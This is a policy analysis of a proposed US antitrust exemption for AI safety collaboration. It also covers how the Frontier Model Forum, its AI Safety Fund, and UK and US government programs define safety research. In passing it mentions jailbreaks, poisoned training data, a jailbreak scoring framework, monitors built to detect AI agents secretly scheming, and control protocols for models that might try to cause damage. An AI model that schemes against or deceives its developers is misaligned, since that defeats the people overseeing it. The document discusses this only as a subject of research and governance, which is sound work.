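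A separate provision covers agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. The list of forbidden conduct does not apply to these agreements. Before starting, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and there is no waiting period. The department must keep the notice confidential and may use it only in connection with the bill's provision on injunctions.

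Under that provision, the attorney general can ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies cannot prove their defense. Even if they can, a court may stop the conduct if the government shows that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

The June amendment gave enforcers more power in some respects, as the table shows.

| | Latta's amendment, June 18, 2026 | Schiff–Banks bill, July 23, 2026 |
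|---|---|---|
| What must be almost entirely for security | The use of the information or assistance | The "relevant action" |
| What the delay provision protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating a delay or making an agreement to delay |
| Who receives notice of a delay | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| When the government can act against companies claiming protection | If either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | If the companies fail to prove their defense, or the government shows that they are likely to increase the covered risks overall |
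| Autonomous improvement of AI | Must create a "reasonable risk" of a listed harm | Must create a "substantial risk" of a listed harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Includes effects on national economic security | Omits economic security |

The changes to the last two rows narrow the exemption. The others mostly help companies, and the change to the government's powers is probably the most important. Under the June text, an agency could have ended a company's protection by finding, on its own, that the company was behaving anticompetitively. The bill doesn't give agencies that power, so the government has to win its case on the collaboration's purpose or its security risk.

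### The cybersecurity law as a model

Schiff's office says the bill tracks the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the office credits with a decade of successful sharing. Under the 2015 act, private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures "for cybersecurity purposes". They may also help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The act defines a cybersecurity purpose as protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability.

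The older law depends only partly on purpose, because it also defines much of what companies may share. It defines a cyber threat indicator as information necessary to describe or identify something such as a software vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control or the harm from an attack. An outsider can tell what a list of hostile network addresses is for. The Schiff–Banks bill covers any information or assistance "relating to" a covered risk, which could include an unpublished training method. Such a method could reveal far more about how a company builds its products than a list of addresses would.

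The bill is stricter in other respects. The 2015 act does not require the cybersecurity purpose to be exclusive, and its antitrust provision does not expressly require companies to prove good faith. The bill's sponsors may have added these conditions to make up for the wider range of information it covers.

However, the bill also shortens the list of forbidden conduct. The 2015 act does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", and the bill omits both items from its list. One plausible reason to omit customer lists is that companies trying to detect distillation may need to compare information about suspicious accounts. It is harder to explain why the bill omits competitive planning, such as release dates and product strategy. Companies would have to discuss such plans when agreeing on a delay, but the list does not apply to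 delays. Congress could restore that item without interfering with most joint research.

The bill takes its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 act. That definition includes state antitrust law only to the extent that it is consistent with federal law, and the bill treats the two as consistent unless they conflict. Companies would therefore probably be protected from many state-law claims as well.

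Schnabel and Crane believe that the 2015 act may have changed little about what antitrust law allowed, while making the law much clearer. The same could be true of the bill's provision on sharing information, but probably not of its provision on coordinated delays, which has no counterpart in the 2015 act. If agreements to delay would otherwise be illegal per se, the bill would change what the law allows.

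### The "insubstantial part" test for charities

American tax law has long used a test much like the bill's. To be exempt from income tax as a charity, an organization must operate "exclusively" for charitable, educational or similar purposes. Under Treasury regulations, it fails this test if "more than an insubstantial part" of its activities serves other purposes. The wording is so close to the bill's that courts might well turn to charity cases for guidance.

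The leading case is *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945). The bureau in Washington, D.C., wanted the Social Security tax exemption available to organizations operated exclusively for scientific or educational purposes. It warned the public about fraud and encouraged businesses to trade honestly. The Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that a single substantial noneducational purpose would destroy the exemption, regardless of the number or importance of the organization's educational purposes. The Court found that an important aim of the bureau, perhaps its main one, was to promote a "profitable business community".

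Companies that fight distillation are in a similar position. They would be keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile governments, but they would also be protecting their revenue, which is a substantial aim. If a court applied the 1945 reasoning strictly, they could lose protection for the activity the sponsors most wanted to allow.

A court would probably try to avoid this, since the bill names distillation. It could treat the savings as a result of the security work rather than as a separate purpose. Similarly, an organization can keep its tax exemption under charity law when businesses benefit incidentally from its educational work.

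But the companies in the instruction-following project could use the same reasoning and describe a better product as a side effect of making the model easier to control. A judge would have to look for evidence of their actual aims. If the product teams chose and paid for the experiments, or if managers approved the project because of expected sales, the commercial benefit would start to look like a purpose.

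Charity law has no reliable number for "insubstantial" either. Under a related rule, lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's activities. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955), a federal appeals court found that political activity taking up less than 5% of a group's time and effort was not substantial, but later courts declined to rely on a fixed percentage. A judge in a charity case can examine spending and staff time over several years, whereas an afternoon's conversation between two researchers would leave much less to measure.

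### Whether purpose is too easy to claim

The main objection to a purpose test is that any company can claim to be acting for safety, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). They were reacting to the campaign for a coordinated slowdown, which the Schiff–Banks bill would also allow, but only for the listed risks.

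Schnabel and Crane answer that the safeguards make it "highly unlikely that the Act's protections could be abused for anticompetitive ends". Their best argument is that the burden of proof would fall on the companies, so a plaintiff would not have to show that a safety purpose was false. Because poor records could lose them the case, companies would have good reason to write down the purpose beforehand and keep their product teams out. Still, a memo stating that a project is meant to improve human oversight takes almost no effort to write, and the companies only have to persuade the court that their account is more likely than not to be true.

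The burden of proof also matters only once someone sues. Companies do not have to notify anyone before sharing information or assistance, so the government and excluded competitors may never learn of the project. Even notices of agreed delays are not public. Requiring a short notice for larger research projects, filed soon after they begin, would let enforcers check them without delaying an urgent warning.

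The internal controls are easier to verify than a motive. An investigator can see who had access to shared files and whether a separate team handled them. Controls work less well for knowledge that people carry in their heads, because an engineer who spends six months on loan to a rival will return knowing a good deal about how it trains its models.

The only results that matter under the injunction provision are those for security. Suppose two companies ran a joint project that honestly aimed to reduce a covered risk and did so slightly, but badly weakened competition between them. If they met the other conditions, the government would have no ground under the bill to stop them, and customers who paid higher prices could not recover damages. Under the rule of reason, a court would at least consider the harm to competition.

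However, this provision could give the government a way to stop some capability-enhancing work. If joint research on oversight also made models much better at improving themselves, the attorney general could argue that the overall risk had increased. Proving this would require forecasting how the technology would develop, which experts often disagree about.

The safeguards are therefore likely to work better against a sham than against honest companies with mixed motives. Rivals who used safety meetings to set prices would fail the good-faith and purpose requirements, and the sharing provision expressly does not permit such conduct. The outcome is harder to predict for two companies that sincerely wanted a more controllable model and also knew that customers would pay for it. They could satisfy the good-faith requirement, set up reasonable controls and perhaps prove an exclusive purpose,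 while sharing many of the methods on which they normally compete. Gail Slater of the think tank American Compass, one of the supporters quoted in the Banks release, concedes that information sharing between rivals "can create competition risk", but considers the exemption well designed to minimize it.

One way to strengthen the bill would be to add a requirement, borrowed from the rule of reason, that companies share only what their joint work reasonably requires. The two developers in the instruction-following project might then be able to exchange attacks and test results but not their complete training methods, unless they could explain why the security work required them. A court could judge whether the sharing was necessary from the technical facts, without having to decide what the companies privately hoped to gain.

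### The defense bill and progress in Congress

Supporters first tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Latta offered his version in the House on June 18, 2026. Schiff and Banks submitted theirs in the Senate on July 13, where it was set aside for possible later action. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, but that it was apparently dropped during negotiations.

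The separate bill followed on July 23, as S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. The House cosponsors include Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also backed the FRONTIER Act. Supporters include Google and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

Each version went to its chamber's judiciary committee. PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the Senate version as still in committee. Neither version appears to have received a committee vote by early December 2026. Any bill Congress has not passed when its current session ends in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

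## How the Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund list their topics

While the Schiff–Banks bill waits in committee, frontier developers already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. They define that information with a list of topics, which their own experts and lawyers helped write. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to work on subjects from its own list. Neither list changes what antitrust law allows, but together they are the best public record of what the largest developers call joint safety work.

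### Members and governance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum still had six members when its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), testified before a congressional subcommittee on June 4. xAI, another frontier developer, is not a member.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations and similar groups. Member fees fund it, and a board of member representatives oversees it. According to its page *Our mission*, the Forum does not lobby. The founders promised an advisory board, and a 2024 version of that page still included plans for one with members from academia and civil society. The current page does not mention it, so the member companies appear to have the final say on what the Forum works on.

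To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, and it must commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. It must also have a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", according to the Forum's *Membership* page. This is very different from an agreement to pause, because each company runs its own process and the requirement doesn't oblige any member to wait for another.

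The Forum defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The definition has no computing threshold. A model stops qualifying once a better one has been in wide use for a year, even if its dangers have not changed.

### From "safety" to "safety and security"

The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set four objectives. Three were safety research, best practices and sharing knowledge about risks. The fourth was to support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, which would have left plenty of room for work that enhances capabilities. The Forum's current mission page omits this fourth objective and lists three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing.

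The rest of the wording has also changed, as the table shows. The third row comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Text | Stated aim | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Founding announcement, July 2023 | "safe and responsible development" | "a wide range of potential risks" |
| Mission page, 2024 | "safe development and deployment" | Risks to "public safety and critical infrastructure" |
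| Information-sharing announcement, March 2025 | "frontier AI safety and security" | Risks to "national security and public safety" |
| Current mission page | "frontier AI safety and security" | Risks to "public safety and security", including weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats |

Adding "security" widened the Forum's subject to include protecting models from theft and attack. The Forum also now names fewer and more severe harms. Bias, privacy and ordinary fraud would fit within "a wide range of potential risks", but the current page does not mention them. To join, members must still publicly acknowledge "societal risks".

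The Frontier Model Forum's home page has used another phrase, "public safety and national security". An industry body can tolerate this variation, but in a statute the wording could decide whether companies may work together against a commercial thief with no link to a foreign government.

### The workstreams

The Forum does its technical work in five workstreams. In those on biology, cyber and nuclear threats, members try to reach a shared understanding of how someone might misuse a model, how to test for it and how to prevent it. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* and *AI-Cyber Workstream* pages, members also want common approaches to thresholds, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. This work is useful but carries some antitrust risk, because if every company has promised to hold back a model that crosses a certain threshold, agreeing on the threshold could affect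 when they release their products.

The nuclear workstream also covers radiological threats, such as an attack on a site that processes radioactive material, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. The security workstream covers the protection of the systems companies use to train and run their models. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* covers safety protocols, including metrics for assessing capabilities and ways to test whether safeguards work.

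The founding announcement had a different list of research areas, which included mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out how a model computes its answers) and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check). Today the Forum has no workstream for either of these, or for research on models that deceive their developers. Two companies that wanted to study deception together through the Forum would have to present it as part of the work on frameworks or as research on dangerous autonomy.

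In November 2026, the cyber work produced a good example of a joint project, a framework for scoring jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* bases the scores on how much capability an attacker gains, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the framework to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. The scores help companies decide which weaknesses to fix first and would do little to improve a model in other ways.

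### What members may share and how they may use it

All the members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent a year defining its scope with their experts and lawyers. It covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as information about who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how;
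- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, offensive hacking or model autonomy.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls this scope "deliberately narrow", but the categories are broader than that suggests. The first includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which would cover o3's stock refusal in the password test, though that flaw is trivial for safety. The announcement also says the sharing is meant to manage key risks to national security and public safety, which would probably exclude this example.

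The third category is more commercially sensitive. If a company warns its rivals that its next model can run a hacking operation for days without help, it gives them important safety information but also reveals how advanced the model is. The published description does not distinguish between released and unreleased models.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. Several carry restrictions such as "for safety and security purposes only", which are the closest the Forum comes in public to excluding capability-enhancing work. Two of the uses are looser. One is "safety-specific model development practices", which include generating training data to close known safety gaps. The other is "Safety Research", which the brief explains circularly as advancing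 AI safety research to promote responsible development. Unlike many of the other entries, this one does not include the word "only".

Under these rules, the two developers in the instruction-following project could swap attacks that made their models ignore instructions, and each could then train its own model to resist them. It is less clear whether they could share the training method, because the three categories describe problems rather than solutions. In practice, the members seem to have gone a little further. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols", which don't obviously belong in any category. They also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to requests that could serve good or bad ends, with datasets for testing this. The Forum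 plans to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members.

The agreement is not public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces these limits. The Forum says that its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but it does not appear to have published an antitrust policy, a charter or bylaws. Many trade associations publish antitrust rules for their meetings, typically with a list of subjects that members must not discuss. The Forum's public pages contain no general ban on joint research that enhances capabilities.

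### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it supports research that promotes responsible development, reduces risks to "public safety and security", and "enables standardized, third-party evaluations of frontier AI capabilities". In April 2024, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* had "capabilities and safety" in the last part. It also mentioned building "frontier models aligned with human values", a phrase broad enough to cover the instruction-following project.

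The Fund approached researchers itself for the first round. It then published three open calls in 2024: *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research*, *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* and *RFP: AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*.

| Round | Topics | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| First round, April 2024 | New ways to evaluate capabilities and risks | By invitation; deployed models only |
| Biosecurity call, November 2024 | Models that help conceal weapons work, use biological design tools, give research help or know how to obtain pathogens; removing dangerous knowledge from models; making safeguards hard to strip out | Frontier models, their applications or relevant tools; one year; at most $600,000 |
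| Cybersecurity call, November 2024 | Offensive hacking; how much AI helps attackers and defenders; phishing and other manipulation of people; forecasting | Frontier models and their deployed versions; one year; at most $600,000 |
| AI agent call, December 2024 | Verifying agents' identity; tracking changes to agents; unexpected behavior; scalable oversight; watermarks and other ways to authenticate media | Frontier models and their deployed versions; one year; at most $500,000 |

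The open calls accepted proposals from universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities". All three calls list their topics as examples and allow "other relevant topics". This wording is harmless in a grant program, where reviewers choose what to fund, but in an antitrust exemption it would remove much of the certainty that a list is supposed to provide.

None of the calls excludes capability-enhancing work. Reviewers had to judge how far a project could improve safety measures, or in the agent call the security of agents, but no criterion covered whether it would also make models more capable. The closest was the ethics criterion, which required applicants to address the "potential downstream implications of the findings". A skeptical reviewer could have used it to turn down a project likely to speed up AI development. The calls also favored publishing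 results openly unless this would be dangerous. Open publication helps from an antitrust point of view because competitors outside the Forum get the results too.

The Fund announced the grants from these calls on December 11, 2025. Eleven recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million in total, or at least $450,000 each on average. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several projects that almost anyone would call safety research. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims, and the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting engineered proteins that could serve as weapons. Other projects are harder to classify. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientists, received a grant for benchmarks on AI-driven experimental design. Such benchmarks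 could reveal dangerous abilities, but they would be just as useful to a company that wanted to sell a better research assistant.

The Forum took over management of the Fund before these awards were announced. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, had run the Fund until June 2025, when the Institute announced that it was closing. In its 2024 calls, the Fund promised that it was "independent of its funders" and that criticizing them would not count against an applicant. That promise is harder to rely on now that the Forum, which the companies' representatives oversee, handles the money. It is not clear from the published pages who now makes the final decision on a grant.

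The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The phrase seems to limit a project's size and focus but not its subject, and a tightly focused project can still make models more capable.

### Why a safety fund pays to measure capabilities

Researchers have to measure a model's biology skills to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's home page describes frontier capability assessments as checks for abilities that could increase risks to the public. Developers then compare the results with thresholds in their safety protocols. The Forum notes in a brief on biological risk that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds. Testing whether a model knows how to fix a failed experiment is much easier for a company than estimating the chance of an attack.

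The nonprofit SecureBio built one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, with the Fund's support. It has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about practical problems in virus research. A high score suggests that a model could help someone who lacks the hands-on knowledge virologists normally pick up in a laboratory. The Fund also supported a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

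Written tests can't show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. In June 2025 the Forum said it was also funding a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. Researchers call the difference between the groups uplift, meaning how much the AI adds to what people could do without it.

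None of this work makes a model more capable by itself, but a developer can train a model to do better on a test, and a good test shows the developer where the model needs to improve. A model that is better at solving problems in virus research is worth more to a drug company. SecureBio makes its questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, which limits this use somewhat, though the safety teams include the developers' own. A rule that permitted joint "capability evaluations" could address this by letting companies share tests and results but forbidding them to train on the questions.

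### The case for a topic list

With a list of topics, people know in advance what they may discuss. The Forum warned in a 2026 brief that legal ambiguity about what companies can share may undermine the sharing. The Forum took a year to define its own scope, but an engineer who finds a new jailbreak can now see that jailbreaks are on the list, and a lawyer can clear such exchanges beforehand.

The Forum's agreement names kinds of information instead of particular projects, so it will cover a jailbreak that someone finds next year. This also partly answers the objection that a list can't include discoveries that nobody has made yet.

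A list also helps decide who should attend meetings. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who work directly on a given risk. Those teams rarely set prices or plan product launches, so their meetings are less likely to stray into discussions that harm competition. An enforcer could check a meeting's agenda and attendance against the list.

All this depends on keeping the list fairly short. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, wants an antitrust safe harbor for AI safety and security that covers much more. In comments to the antitrust agencies, CEI said the safe harbor should extend to model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time, and to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Both can cause real harm, but reducing them also makes a model a better product, so rivals could do much of their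 ordinary product research together if these topics were on the list.

### The case against

The Frontier Model Forum's lists of topics go out of date. Its website showed four workstreams in 2025, and by 2026 the menu had gained a fifth, on nuclear threats. The 2025 agreement doesn't mention distillation, and the category for "unauthorized access" fits it poorly, since a company can distill a model through ordinary accounts. The Forum's *AI Security Workstream* page now includes a February 2026 publication on distillation. Even so, the Forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it, so adding a topic to a private list doesn't make lawyers comfortable with members discussing it.

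The Forum could add these topics quickly because its members control it, but that control would be a serious weakness in an antitrust exemption. If a statute protected work on "the topics listed by the Frontier Model Forum", six competitors could widen their own legal protection at a board meeting. They might be tempted to do so because work on some topics, such as fighting distillation, also protects their revenue. The Forum might also not remain the only industry body whose list a statute could cite. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to create this separate body without government oversight. Congress could instead write the first list itself and let an agency add to it after public comment. That would be slower, but the companies could not change the list on their own.

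The most serious objection to defining safety research by topic is that the topic doesn't determine what the research produces. The Fund lists scalable oversight for good reason, because people need to be able to supervise systems that work faster or know more than they do. But the same methods can also make models more capable. Developers train models partly on judgments of the models' answers, so better judgments of difficult work produce a model that does difficult work better. In its call, the Fund even recommends, as background on oversight, a paper about AutoGen, a framework for building applications from several AI agents that exchange messages. Two rivals could spend a year working on this listed topic and end up with much stronger products.

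A more careful list would name activities as well as subjects. It might permit companies to exchange attacks, tests and results on a listed risk, but not training methods. That rule would exclude most of the capability-enhancing work that worries critics. The Fund's biosecurity call includes removing dangerous knowledge from a model and making its safeguards hard to strip out. The rule would also exclude both of these topics, because they depend on how a company trains the model.

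## How government institutes and public grant programs describe fundable safety research

Governments also have to describe safety research when they fund it. Like the AI Safety Fund, they can define it more loosely than an antitrust exemption could, because reviewers read every proposal. Britain's main funder is the AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests frontier models and has run three grant programs since 2024. Its American counterpart mostly signs agreements with developers, while the agency that houses it runs a research consortium with hundreds of members. Frontier developers take part in several of these arrangements, sometimes alongside rivals.

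### Three British grant programs

The oldest program, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, has the clearest definition. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants from what was then the AI Safety Institute, defines systemic safety as "the attempt to safeguard societies and key infrastructure within them" from the risks of using AI. The institute contrasted this with model safety, which tries to make the models themselves safer. Research on how courts could cope with AI-generated fake evidence would fit the definition, while training a model to refuse to make such evidence would count as model safety. The institute chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each.

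The institute drew this line because it was already working on models and wanted to add something different. But the line would also exclude nearly all capability-enhancing work, since helping a hospital cope when its AI tools fail doesn't make any model better at tasks in general. An antitrust exemption limited to systemic safety would be of little use to frontier developers, because it would also exclude the instruction-following project and the exchange of jailbreaks.

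The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards against misuse, control protocols, aligning AI with human intentions, and building resilience. Control protocols are meant to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Like the Forum's AI Safety Fund, the Challenge Fund accepted other topics. Only universities and nonprofits could apply, so frontier developers could not.

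The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Funders ask for this so that they don't pay for work that would happen anyway. A similar antitrust rule would let rivals cooperate only on research that none of them would do alone. It would probably exclude the instruction-following project, because customers pay for models that follow instructions and each company has its own reasons to develop them. But the state laws already push large developers to test for weapons risks by themselves, so a strict version of the rule would also block joint work on those tests, even though they are among the clearest cases of safety research.

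The Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025, is much larger. It began with £15 million and eventually awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the eligible scope as research that "contributes to AI alignment and control". The institute's *Our priority research areas* divides this into two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

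The second question could easily cover the instruction-following project, at least if the applicants tied it to dangerous actions. Applicants could also propose problems the institute had not listed, and the institute suggested looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Two competing developers so indirectly helped describe what a public program would fund.

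None of the documents for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project excludes research that also makes models more capable, whereas a call from the US National Science Foundation excludes general performance gains. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute told applicants that work on hardware security or data privacy was in scope if it was linked to AI safety and security risks, which is in effect a test of the work's purpose.

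The program's funders expect some of the research to become a product. A for-profit applicant may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in which case investors take a stake in the company, and the guidance describes the aim as accelerating "commercial alignment solutions". Under the Schiff–Banks bill, companies could lose their protection if their research had a commercial purpose of that size. The funders worry that nobody will use the research, while the bill's sponsors had to reassure people who think companies will profit too much from it.

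Frontier developers are involved in the Alignment Project mainly as funders. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed it at launch, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now also lists OpenAI and Microsoft, along with government bodies from Canada and Australia and several philanthropies. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Companies and consortia could also apply, so the rules did not stop two rivals from proposing a joint project, although a grant of around £1 million was unlikely to attract them.

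Recipients own what they produce, but they give the Alignment Project a royalty-free license that it can pass on to others. It is unclear whether that license lets every company in the coalition use the results. If it does, no single developer can keep a finding from the others. Publication depends on the project and the funder, and the institute warned that venture-backed projects might have commercial secrets to protect. The Systemic AI Safety Grants were stricter, requiring grantees to make every reasonable effort to share their results with the public and to release any software under an open-source license. Of all these terms, this openness requirement would do most to reassure an antitrust enforcer.

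The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. But in October 2026 the British government announced a national AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two direct competitors, will together provide it with up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is far larger than any of the grants.

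### The American agreements and the consortium

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI works through voluntary testing agreements with five frontier developers and does not run a large grant program.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the latest of these agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on May 5, 2026. They cover evaluations before and after a model's release, and research on measuring frontier models' capabilities and improving AI security. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do without them.

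The agreements are also meant to drive "voluntary product improvements". NIST probably means safer products, but the phrase covers any improvement. A developer that learned from CAISI why its model kept failing at a long hacking task could fix the weakness and sell a more capable model.

Each company signs its own agreement with the government, so the agreements do not commit rivals to one another. Competitors can still coordinate through a shared partner, which antitrust lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. If CAISI found a weakness in one model and warned all five companies, the antitrust risk would be small because the government would have decided what to share. The risk would be greater if the companies used their meetings with CAISI to agree on a common release schedule, and an official's approval would not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies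 argued that federal officials had known of and tacitly accepted their program to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

The NIST consortium, which started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, brought together more than 280 organizations, including rivals such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and outside partners pool staff, equipment and data. They contribute expertise, models, data or products and work in task groups on subjects such as evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply.

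Some of the consortium's membership terms would suit a joint research project between rivals. Each organization's agreement must name everyone who takes part, even temporarily, so an enforcer could check whether a company had sent safety researchers or its head of product. The publicity terms are less helpful because they make the consortium harder for outsiders to follow. Members may describe it in public only with a fixed paragraph that NIST has written, and NIST asks to review opinion articles before they are published. These terms do not necessarily limit research papers.

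| Program | Eligible work | Stated exclusions | Publication and ownership | Can competing developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK, 2024) | Protecting society and infrastructure from the risks of AI use | Model safety falls outside the definition | Grantee owns results, must try to make them public and must release software as open source | Eligible businesses could apply; the project lead had to be in the UK |
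| Challenge Fund (UK, 2025) | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience; other topics on safe and secure AI | Research that would happen without the grant | Set in the grant agreement | No, only universities and nonprofits |
| Alignment Project (UK, 2025) | Preventing misaligned AI systems from attempting or carrying out dangerous actions | No subject, if it is linked to safety or security risks | Grantee owns results and licenses them to the program; publication case by case | Yes, as funders and in principle as applicants |
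| CAISI agreements (US, 2024–2026) | Testing models before and after release; research on capabilities and AI security | None announced | No promise to publish; the agreements allow classified testing | Yes, but each signs separately with the government |
| NIST AI Consortium (US, since 2023) | Measuring and evaluating AI, to promote its development and use | None in the call for members | Set in the membership agreement | Yes, as members |

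### What the new names changed

Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*, the change reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute's grants changed less than its renaming suggests. The Alignment Project came five months after the renaming and is closer to the core of AI safety than anything the institute had funded before. In October 2026, the institute's home page still gave its goal as making sure that advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial". The main loss seems to have been in the range of topics. The Systemic AI Safety Grants covered AI's effects on education, the media and the legal system, whereas the later programs tie most of their topics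 to misuse, loss of control or threats to security.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and the Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. The institute's 2024 announcement of those agreements described research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks. The 2026 announcement refers to capabilities, national security and "the state of international AI competition", but does not use the word "safety".

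The shift is clearest in the consortium's wording, because NIST reused its own sentences. On its page for the original consortium, NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent" and would build a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". NIST's current call for members repeats the sentence without either phrase, and the members now build "a measurement science for super intelligence". In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). AI companies normally use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so a reader who didn't know about the order could easily think the consortium was a project to build one.

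NIST also changed the skills it wants from members. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the list in a revised membership agreement and had asked for work on "reducing ideological bias". The October 2026 list leaves out those three, as well as trustworthy AI and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It adds security vulnerabilities and keeps explainability and interpretability.

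NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and gave it the goals of innovation, adoption and promoting American AI technology. Much of the work is still recognizable. The task group on chemical and biological security is starting again, and another will look at misinformation, leaks of sensitive data and flawed reasoning in language models. Fixing flawed reasoning would improve almost any product, so under the old name a critic could have objected that this was product research. It now fits the consortium's stated purpose, which is partly to promote the development of AI.

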